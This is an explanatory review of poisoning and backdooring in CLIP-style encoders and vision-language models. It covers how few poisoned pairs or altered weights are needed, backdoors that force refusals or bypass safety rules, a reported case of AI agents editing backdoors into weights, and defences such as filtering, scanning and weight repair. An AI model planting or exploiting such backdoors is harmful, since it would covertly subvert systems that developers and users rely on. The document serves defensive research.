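CLIP's contrastive loss moves an image's embedding towards its caption's embedding whether or not the caption is true. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how many false pairs it takes to change a model's behaviour. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the 3 million pairs of CC-3M, adding a few poisoned pairs to each training set.

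Their first attack aimed to make the model give one photograph a specific wrong label from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Three hostile pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, were enough in 40% of trials. A random guess would match the attacker's label 0.1% of the time.

The second attack planted a backdoor, so that any image with a small printed pattern would get the attacker's label. This took more poisoned data than the first attack. With 300 hostile pairs, or 0.01% of the training data, the backdoor worked 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. Earlier backdoor attacks on supervised models, using correctly labelled poison, had needed about 1% on average. The pattern covered only about 0.5% of the image but largely determined the embedding. Adding it to two unrelated photographs raised their cosine similarity from about 0.1 to 0.78.

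Neither attack significantly lowered the models' zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images, so a standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed the poisoning. Larger image encoders were easier to backdoor. The backdoor attack never worked on a model with 1 million weights, but it worked sometimes at 5 million and consistently at 30 million.

Carlini and Terzis also trained linear probes on the poisoned encoders, using 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs. In the single-photograph attack, the probe was vulnerable whenever the zero-shot classifier was. In the backdoor attack, the zero-shot classifier was sometimes vulnerable when the probe was not. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps poisoning moves patched images towards the attacker's captions, which may affect a probe less because it doesn't use text. Developers can't rely on using a probe for protection, because some backdoors affected the probes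 too.

### Controlling the image but not the caption

In the 2021 study, Carlini and Terzis assume that the attacker can add both an image and its caption, but someone who buys an expired domain, as in the 2023 study, controls only the image because the caption is fixed in the index. The low poisoning rates from the 2021 study therefore don't directly show what an attacker could do with $60 worth of domains.

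Carlini and colleagues tested the weaker attacker on LAION-400M. They selected images with suitable captions from domains costing no more than $1,000 in total, replaced those images in their own copy of the dataset, and trained a CLIP model with a ViT-Base encoder on it. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen photograph as intended in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter classify a chosen harmless image as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

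This is the best evidence that cheap access to the data can let an attacker change a model, since it combines a realistic attacker with a dataset as large as CLIP's. But the experiment was small, with only one model trained for the misclassification test. It also covers only errors that the attacker chose for particular images, not a backdoor that works on any image, which took 100 times as many hostile pairs in the 2021 study.

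### Number or fraction

Larger datasets are safer from attacks that need a fixed fraction of the data, because the attacker has to add more examples. For instance, 300 poisoned pairs make up 0.01% of a dataset with 3 million pairs but only 0.00001% of one with 3 billion. A larger dataset gives no protection if the attack needs only a fixed number of examples.

The strongest evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples, regardless of dataset size, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred of these documents were too few, but 250 made the backdoor work at every model size,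 although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

In a smaller experiment on a different backdoor, training the poisoned model further on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly. The results may not hold for larger models or subtler behaviour, and none of them involve images.

Carlini and Terzis ran a similar test on CLIP by shrinking the training set while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 75, it was just as strong in datasets of up to a million pairs but weaker at 2 and 3 million. Above some threshold, then, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their fraction of the dataset, but the threshold seemed to rise with the size of the dataset.

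The attacks on a single chosen image don't support a fixed number either.

| Training data | Hostile examples | Share of data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, 3 million pairs | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| YFCC, 15 million pairs | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| LAION-400M, images replaced but captions unchanged | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

Fifteen hostile pairs in YFCC worked half as often as three in CC-3M, so the number of hostile pairs isn't all that matters. YFCC's captions are much noisier, which may explain some of the difference. The LAION-400M attacker was also weaker, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. For captioned images, the evidence supports the conclusion that making a dataset larger is a poor defence, because a tiny share of hostile data can still work. However, nobody has shown that the required number of hostile pairs stays constant in datasets with billions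 of pairs.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding clean data creates a backdoor that the poisoned examples couldn't create on their own. This is surprising because clean data would seem at worst to leave an attack as strong as before.

Their only image experiment used MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. They trained a simple network on correctly labelled digits, then fine-tuned it on data that included 500 poisoned examples. These were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled "7". The data also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. They tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 would make the network classify it as a 7.

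It did so only 9.8% of the time. When the team added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the rise depended on the kind of clean data, not just the amount.

The leaf group's example shows why this can happen. Suppose every rusted leaf in the model's training set has a blue sticker and the label "healthy". The training data doesn't show whether the rust or the sticker is the reason for the label. If somebody adds correctly labelled rusted leaves without stickers, only the sticker still predicts "healthy". The model may then classify a leaf with another disease as healthy because it has a sticker.

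Clarke and colleagues describe the same idea with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

L is the share of the poisoned behaviour that appears when the trigger is present in a new setting, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constant a represents how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task, and c, which is much larger, represents how hard it is to link the behaviour to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

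The formula matches the general shape of their results with language models. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were number sequences written by a model that had been told to answer in German, each following a prompt that mentioned "Michael". A model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary number sequences to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

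None of these experiments tested pretraining. Web-scale datasets already contain a lot of clean, contrasting data, so adding more may have little effect. The backdoors in CLIP did not get stronger as the training set grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. In one of the language experiments, adding clean data began to weaken the effect once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. The 300 hostile pairs in CC-3M were sparser still, averaging about one in every ten batches.

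The finding matters most for how developers test data. A team might train a small model on a suspicious collection, see no bad behaviour and approve the collection. It could still create a backdoor once the team mixes it with clean data of the same kind.

### Defences during and after training

Several defences try to stop CLIP-style models from learning false image-caption pairs, or to repair the damage afterwards. CleanCLIP (2023) fine-tunes a trained model on clean data, training the image and text encoders separately as well as together. This weakens the link between a trigger and the attacker's caption, but it requires image-caption pairs that the developer already trusts.

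RoCLIP, also from 2023, works during pretraining. It sometimes replaces an image's caption with the one from a random pool whose embedding is most similar to the image's. A photo of a rusted leaf with the false caption "healthy potato leaf" might get "rust on a wheat leaf" instead. This breaks many false pairs, but it can also replace accurate captions with worse ones.

SafeCLIP, from 2024, first trains the image and text encoders separately, then briefly trains them together. It sorts image-caption pairs into safe and risky groups by how similar each image is to its caption. Only safe pairs go into the contrastive loss, while images and captions from risky pairs train their encoders separately. The sorting can waste a lot of data. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 0.5% of the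 data was poisoned, SafeCLIP put more than 70% of the clean data in the risky group.

Their own method, OTCCLIP, also looks for a better caption in a pool, but compares the parts of each image with the words of each caption instead of using one embedding for each. It calculates a matching cost

M = min Σ T_uv (1 − S_uv),

where S_uv is the similarity between image patch u and word v, and T_uv is how much of the patch's weight goes to that word. Every patch has to give away all its weight and every word has to receive its share, so one good match can't hide several bad ones. (The full method adds a term that makes the minimum faster to compute.)

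For example, an image might have two patches, one showing a leaf and one a rust spot, each with a weight of 0.5. If the caption's words are "leaf" and "rust", and each patch has a similarity of 0.8 to its matching word, the cost is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the words are "leaf" and "healthy", the rust spot has to match "healthy". If that similarity is 0.2, the cost rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the method would choose the first caption. Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduced attack success to 0% in most of their tests, with better accuracy on clean images than earlier defences.

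The three older defences do much worse against an attack designed to produce more convincing captions. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested them on CLIP models trained on a million pairs from CC-3M. The first two columns show how often a chosen image got the wrong label when the captions came from an earlier attack and from the new one, respectively. The last column shows how often a search containing a trigger sentence returned the attacker's chosen kind of image first.

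| Defence | Chosen image, earlier attack | Chosen image, new attack | Trigger sentence, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 95.8% | 98.7% |
| RoCLIP | 33.3% | 70.8% | 91.2% |
| CleanCLIP | 45.8% | 75.0% | 86.6% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.0% | 64.2% | 61.0% |

Every defence helped, and SafeCLIP helped most, but none came close to stopping the new attack. The tests on chosen images used only 24 targets, so a difference of four percentage points is one image. CleanCLIP had 100,000 clean pairs, a tenth as many as in the whole training set.

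All these models were also small by current standards. CLIP trained on 400 times as many pairs and SigLIP 2 on 10,000 times as many. At that scale, a defence that searches a pool of captions or sorts every pair has to handle a much wider range of subjects, and these results don't show whether it can.

### Filtering and selecting the data

Developers can also try to remove poison before training. The CLIP similarity filter behind LAION-400M removes some mismatched image-text pairs, though it was meant to improve data quality. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on 19 attack set-ups. On average, it removed 37% of the poison, ranging from 97% or more in some simple attacks to almost none in several subtler ones, where the text plausibly described the image.

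TraceGuard looks for patterns across the whole dataset instead of judging each pair alone. One of its measures finds the ten images most similar to a given image and compares their captions with its own:

S_i = (1/10) Σ_j cos(y_i, y_j),

where y_i is the embedding of the image's caption and the y_j are the embeddings of its neighbours' captions. A rusted leaf described as healthy would have a low score if similar images had captions about rust. Other measures make the comparison in the opposite direction, look for unusually common phrases, and check whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard ranks every example on these measures and removes those that several rankings place near the top.

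Across the 19 set-ups, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones on average. After training on the filtered data, attack success was at most 1% in 13 cases. In one comparison, TraceGuard and RoCLIP both reduced an attack's success by about 20 points, but performance on clean data fell by 0.5 points with TraceGuard and by 59 with RoCLIP.

Removing most of the poison doesn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the hostile captions from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%. In a separate test, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected left the success rate at 79%, while removing all of it lowered the rate to 1.6%. This is consistent with the earlier results, since a few surviving examples can be enough for an attack to work.

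TraceGuard is also unproven at the poisoning rates an attacker could achieve on the web. When Li and colleagues varied the rate for one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. The attack on CC-3M needed to poison only 0.01% of the data to create a backdoor. An attacker who knew how TraceGuard worked could also change the attack to hide more poison from it, though some of these changes weakened the attack.

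Even a filter that worked well at low poisoning rates would discard far more clean data than poison. Suppose 100 pairs in a dataset of a million are poisoned. At TraceGuard's average detection and false-positive rates, the filter would remove 98 of them along with about 54,000 clean pairs. In tests on data with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data in single-source datasets and 20% in a mixture. Some of the discarded pairs could show the rare subjects that a pretraining set most needs, because unusual but genuine examples can also look suspicious.

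Image-only datasets have no captions to compare. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) trained simple classifiers on embeddings from a large pretrained model to detect altered images in automatically selected data. Their best classifier separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from altered copies with 100% accuracy in a test on at most 900 images. The alterations were pixel changes calculated to make a classifier fail, so the test doesn't show that the detector would notice a sticker on a leaf, or any other backdoor made from ordinary-looking photographs.

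The paper also describes PatchSearch, a 2023 defence against visible triggers in self-supervised models. It trains a model on the suspect data, uses that model to find images that seem to contain a trigger, removes them and trains again. Training an encoder the size of DINOv3 twice would be very expensive.

Balanced sampling could favour an attacker because it keeps a larger share of rare subjects than of common ones. In the earlier example of selfies, meals and leaves, it kept every leaf photograph, so a hostile one would be certain to reach the training set, compared with a one-in-ten chance under random sampling. The size of the effect in a real pipeline would depend on where the encoder places the hostile images and how many genuine ones surround them.

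## Backdoors in shared pretrained weights

Poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a model during training. An attacker can also alter the weights of a trained encoder and offer the modified copy for download. This second attack avoids the difficulty of getting poisoned images into a web-scale dataset, but it works only if developers download the modified copy.

One altered encoder can affect many products because developers reuse encoders in similar ways. Suppose the leaf group freezes a downloaded encoder and trains a linear probe, whose scores Wz depend on the image only through its embedding z. If the encoder gives a photo of a rusted leaf with the trigger added the same embedding as a photo of a healthy leaf, the two photos get identical scores for any W. The attacker doesn't need the group's photos, or even to know that the group exists. Another developer who trains a different probe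 on the same encoder gets the same fault, provided the new task also has a class for healthy leaves.

Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem, because the altered encoder gives images without the trigger almost the same embeddings as the original does.

### What file formats and signatures prove

A downloaded model can be unsafe in three ways. Its file can contain malicious code, its publisher can be an impostor, or its weights can produce hidden behaviour even though the file is valid.

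Files in Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to save PyTorch models, can contain code that runs when a program loads them. That code could steal passwords while the image classifier works normally. Formats such as safetensors store only arrays of numbers and a description of their layout, so loading the weights doesn't run any code from the file.

An attacker can publish a model under a name that resembles a trusted one, or take over the trusted publisher's account. A hash on the download page lets users check that they received the file the page describes, but many pages lack one and many users don't check. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models, and found 22 linked pages with no hash. One well-liked model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page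 mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. But anyone able to edit a listing could have changed both the link and the hash, so that a substituted file would pass the check.

Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures. The publisher signs the weights file with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Users still need a reliable way to know whose key it is, and anyone who steals the private key can sign files too.

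Neither safe file formats nor signatures show that the training was clean. A backdoor consists of ordinary numbers, so a safe format will store it like any other weights. If a publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the signature on the finished model will still be valid. Signatures do stop a third party from passing off an altered copy of a well-known encoder as the original, if users check them.

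### From traffic signs to shared encoders

Gu and colleagues were also early to test whether a backdoor survives transfer learning. They trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs and planted a backdoor that made it misclassify any sign with the trigger. The backdoored detector classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor.

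They then adapted the detector to Swedish signs, as a user might. They froze its convolutional layers and retrained the three layers above them from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. The resulting detector was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger. A Swedish detector built from the US model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the detector built from the backdoored model and by 2.5 points in the other.

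The backdoor survived in a much weaker form, since the Swedish detector still classified most triggered signs correctly. A strengthened version lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs, but it also lowered accuracy to 68.3% on clean signs, a drop that a careful user might have noticed.

Four years later, in *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) attacked the encoder instead of a complete detector. They altered encoders that were already trained, including one that Google had trained on ImageNet and OpenAI's CLIP. They then acted as the user, freezing each encoder and either training a small classifier on its embeddings or, with CLIP, classifying images zero-shot. They measured attack success as the share of test images containing the trigger that were classified as the attacker's chosen class.

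| Encoder and use | Task | Clean accuracy, original encoder | Clean accuracy, altered encoder | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 76.5% | 78.4% | 98.93% |
| Google, trained classifier | Everyday objects | 95.7% | 95.7% | 99.99% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 82.4% | 82.1% | 99.33% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Everyday objects | 97.1% | 96.7% | 99.81% |
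| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.8% | 29.8% | 99.82% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Everyday objects | 94.6% | 92.8% | 99.96% |

With the original encoders, 2% to 10% of images with the trigger were classified as the chosen class in these tasks, so nearly all of the effect came from the altered weights. A user comparing accuracy on clean images would have seen little difference, and in one case an improvement.

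A single altered encoder could also carry backdoors for three unrelated tasks at once, with success rates of 93%, 100% and 100%. But the attacker had to choose the tasks and classes in advance. The attack also depended on whether the user's classifier recognised the example image that the attacker had picked to represent the class. Success was 99.7% with an example that the classifier recognised, but 11.6% and 0.2% with two that it misclassified. An altered encoder therefore doesn't automatically endanger every product built on it.

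### Vision-language models

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, extended the idea to models that answer in words. They altered a large CLIP encoder and EVA, an encoder trained by masked reconstruction. (They call both self-supervised, using the term broadly to include learning from captions.) They then put the altered encoders into two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, whose developers keep the encoder frozen, and changed nothing else.

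The attack was meant to make each model describe a picture the attacker chose instead of the image it received. With the trigger present, LLaVA did this in 100% of tests on five datasets, and MiniGPT-4 in 98% to 99%. On ordinary images, LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by only 1.4 points on average. The attack also succeeded every time when the same encoder was used in a version of LLaVA with a language model almost twice as large. This is direct evidence that one altered encoder can affect several products without further work by the attacker.

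A backdoor that works in a classifier may fail in a vision-language model. When Liu and Zhang applied the BadEncoder method to the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, it succeeded only 2.2% of the time and badly damaged the model's performance on ordinary images. To fool a classifier, an attack has to move one short embedding into the right region, whereas a vision-language model bases its description on tens of thousands of numbers that the encoder produces from patches of the image.

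Complete vision-language models that somebody else has fine-tuned can also carry backdoors into the systems of developers who download them. The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) plants backdoors through poisoned fine-tuning data, not through an inherited encoder. It tests 12 attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with about 1% of the training examples poisoned. The attacks try to make the model do one of five things: refuse to answer, add the attacker's text to an answer, ignore safety rules, name the wrong concept or describe a different image. The table gives success rates for LLaVA.

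| Where the trigger appears | Naming the wrong concept | The other four behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 53–73% | 98–100% |
| Image only | 0–70% | 0–99.9% |
| Text and image | 36–78% | 98–100% |

Triggers in the user's text are the most reliable, while those in images range from having no effect to working almost every time. Results also depend on the model. One image attack made LLaVA refuse to answer 97.3% of the time but Qwen2.5-VL only 64.3%. Some of the lower figures are no higher than the rate without an attack. LLaVA ignored its safety rules in 31% to 32% of tests under the weakest image attacks, compared with 35.6% for the untouched model.

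The poisoned models also captioned ordinary images better than the originals did, because the fine-tuning data included thousands of clean captions. LLaVA's caption score rose from 106 to about 126. A higher test score after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that the data was safe.

According to *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), published in November, AI agents can now edit backdoors directly into a vision-language model's weights.

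### Does fine-tuning clean a model?

Training on clean data can't remove a backdoor from a frozen encoder, because none of the altered weights change. The backdoor in the Swedish sign detector did become much weaker even though the convolutional layers were frozen, probably because the wrong answers also depended on the layers that the user replaced.

Fine-tuning an unfrozen encoder can remove a backdoor, but it may not, because the task loss doesn't penalise a response that no task image triggers. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned their backdoored CLIP encoder for three epochs on 30,000 clean photographs, almost 19 times as many as the leaf group has for training. Attack success fell only from 100% to 94.2%. They tried only one amount of data, so the result doesn't show how much would have been enough.

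Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They planted six kinds of backdoor in the layers that connect a vision encoder to a language model, then continued training on clean data. The table gives the range of success rates across the six attacks.

| Model and task | Before clean fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | Attacks still above 80% |
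|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 82–100% | 28–98% | 5 of 6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 92–100% | 88–99% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 96–100% | 5–96% | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 97–100% | 0–94% | 1 of 6 |

Fine-tuning on clean data hardly helped LLaVA. For the Qwen3-VL model that answers questions, it cut attack success below 8% in five of six cases, but the model's score on ordinary questions in those cases dropped from about 84% to between 9% and 65%. In the sixth case, the score held at 86% and the backdoor still worked 94% of the time. The results for captions were less extreme, and one attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 4.9% with no loss of caption quality. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it has.

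The learning rate may explain part of this variation. Larger steps move weights further from their altered values, but they also overwrite useful features. Developers often choose a low rate to preserve a good encoder, which might also preserve a backdoor. These comparisons don't isolate the learning rate, however. Researchers would need to fine-tune one altered encoder at several rates, with the same images and number of steps, and measure both attack success and ordinary accuracy.

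### Scanning an encoder before use

Early backdoor detectors did badly on altered encoders. Jia and colleagues tested two on classifiers built with their altered encoders. One gave every altered classifier a score below its alarm threshold, and the other did no better than guessing on a set of ten clean and ten altered classifiers. A later detector, designed for encoders, detected those altered with the BadEncoder method. But Liu and Zhang had trained their altered CLIP encoder to avoid the sign this detector relies on. A score below 0.1 suggests a backdoor, and their encoder scored 0.220, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223.

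Those detectors scan classifiers or image encoders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, developed one for text encoders, which a developer needs for zero-shot classification. They found that when a sentence contains a trigger, the encoder's attention concentrates on it and the embeddings of all the words become unusually similar. They measure this with the average cosine similarity over every pair of tokens:

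Sim = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j cos(x_i, x_j),

where N is the number of tokens and x_i is the encoder's output for token i. For two tokens with outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the four terms are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so Sim is 0.5. If the second output moves to (0.8, 0.6), Sim rises to 0.9. In the study, sentences with triggers typically scored around 0.8, well above ordinary ones.

Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, the method searches for an artificial token that would make the words of many different sentences converge in this way. The search also found such a token for OpenAI's official CLIP, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a natural weakness rather than tampering, so finding one doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. To separate the two cases, they check how the search's loss changes around the token. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around planted backdoors and an irregular surface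 around natural ones.

The evaluation covered 1,800 altered encoders and 1,800 clean ones. On average, the method detected 88.9% of the altered encoders, and 91.9% of its alarms were correct. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, averaged 89.9% across the six test settings. A scan on one graphics card took about five and a half minutes on average.

Half of the encoders in this test had backdoors, probably a far higher share than among real downloads. The published figures imply false alarms on about 9% of the clean models. If 10 of 1,000 encoders had backdoors, the scan would flag about 9 of those and nearly 90 clean ones, so an alarm would be a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering.

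The method also assumes that the defender has the full weights and that the trigger is a fixed piece of text that works in any sentence. It compares the suspect model with an official or earlier version that the defender assumes is clean. Without that comparison, it detected none of the altered encoders in one test. It scans only the text encoder, so it can't show whether the image encoder is clean.

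### Checking each image during use

A developer who can't obtain a clean reference can look for triggers in incoming images instead. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into 256 patches, hides them one after another and records the embedding at each step. An ordinary image's embedding changes gradually as more of the image is hidden. A triggered image's embedding hardly changes at first, because it depends almost entirely on the trigger, but it jumps once enough of the trigger is hidden.

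The method finds the jump by clustering. It measures the average distance between the first five embeddings, where distance is one minus cosine similarity, and multiplies it by a constant s to get a radius. Embeddings that can't be linked by steps within that radius fall into separate clusters, and more than one cluster raises an alarm. Suppose s is 50. If the first embeddings of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average, the radius is 0.05, and a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence. If those of an ordinary image are 0.01 apart, the radius is 0.5 and the same change causes no split. (These distances are invented.)

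Across five attacks on different encoders, the defense caught 82.8% to 97.0% of triggered images, and attack success fell from 83–100% to 3–8%. On LLaVA with an encoder altered by Liu and Zhang's method, the defense caught 97% of triggered images, while two older defenses caught 41% and 7%.

It also wrongly flagged 17% to 28% of ordinary images. If the developer rejects every flagged image, a CLIP classifier's accuracy on ordinary images falls from 61.4% to 46.9%. If 50 of 1,000 images sent to LLaVA contained a trigger, the same proportion as in the test, the method would flag about 48 of them and about 226 ordinary images. The leaf group could have a person check the flagged photographs, but a service that handles millions of images a day probably couldn't.

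BackdoorIDS needs no training or extra data, but its user has to choose s. Huang and colleagues used 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. Checking an image took about 3.2 seconds with LLaVA, which takes 9.9 seconds to answer without the check. On one CLIP model, detection failed when the images were heavily compressed, which matters for photographs that have passed through websites or messaging apps. The backdoor also stays in the weights, so the developer must keep running the check for as long as the model is in use.

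### Removing the backdoor from the weights

Yang and colleagues propose a repair that is more precise than further fine-tuning. Let W₀ be a pretrained weight matrix, W the suspect version, and ΔW = W − W₀ the change between them. The defender uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of ΔW. The defender also briefly fine-tunes a copy of W₀ on 64 clean examples and finds the main directions of the resulting change.

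Most directions in the two changes matched to within 30 degrees. But in each of the six attacks, one direction in the backdoored model was more than 70 degrees from every direction in the clean one. Yang and colleagues call such directions hijacked. Ordinary clean fine-tuning left at least 93% of the change along them, measured by its squared size, which helps explain why so many backdoors survived.

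The repair subtracts only the hijacked part:

W_repaired = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ,

where each column of D is a hijacked direction of length one. Suppose ΔW has a single row, (2, 1), and the hijacked direction is (0, 1). The subtraction removes (0, 1) from the change and leaves (2, 0), so the model keeps what it learned along the other direction.

This repair reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. Scores on ordinary images mostly changed little, although one LLaVA model's question-answering score fell from 70.2% to 61.4%. The repair also did little harm to models without a backdoor, so a developer could apply it as a precaution. When an attacker who knew the method trained a backdoor to resemble a clean update, Yang and colleagues had to lower their angle threshold from 50 to 20 degrees to bring attack success back to 0%.

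They also tried the repair on a CLIP encoder altered by Liu and Zhang's method. The attack's success rate fell from 96.9% to 6.8%, not far above the 2.7% of cases in which a clean model produced the attacker's description by chance. Caption quality rose slightly.

The main limitation is that the defender must have W₀ and be able to trust it. Anyone who has the original CLIP weights can use them instead of an altered copy, so the repair is most useful when the suspect model has also learned something worth keeping. If W₀ already contains the backdoor, for example because the original developer trained on poisoned web data, the backdoor isn't part of ΔW and the subtraction can't remove it.

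### Known cases

None of these studies documents an attacker compromising a real vision system through altered pretrained weights. The researchers made and tested the altered models themselves. In the nearest thing to a field trial, Gu and colleagues tested their altered detector on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, and it misread the sign as a speed-limit sign.

The lack of a documented case is only partly reassuring, because an altered encoder can pass every ordinary accuracy test. A company that found a misclassified image would have little reason to suspect the weights. To investigate, it would need to have kept the image, the exact model file and a trustworthy copy of the original encoder.
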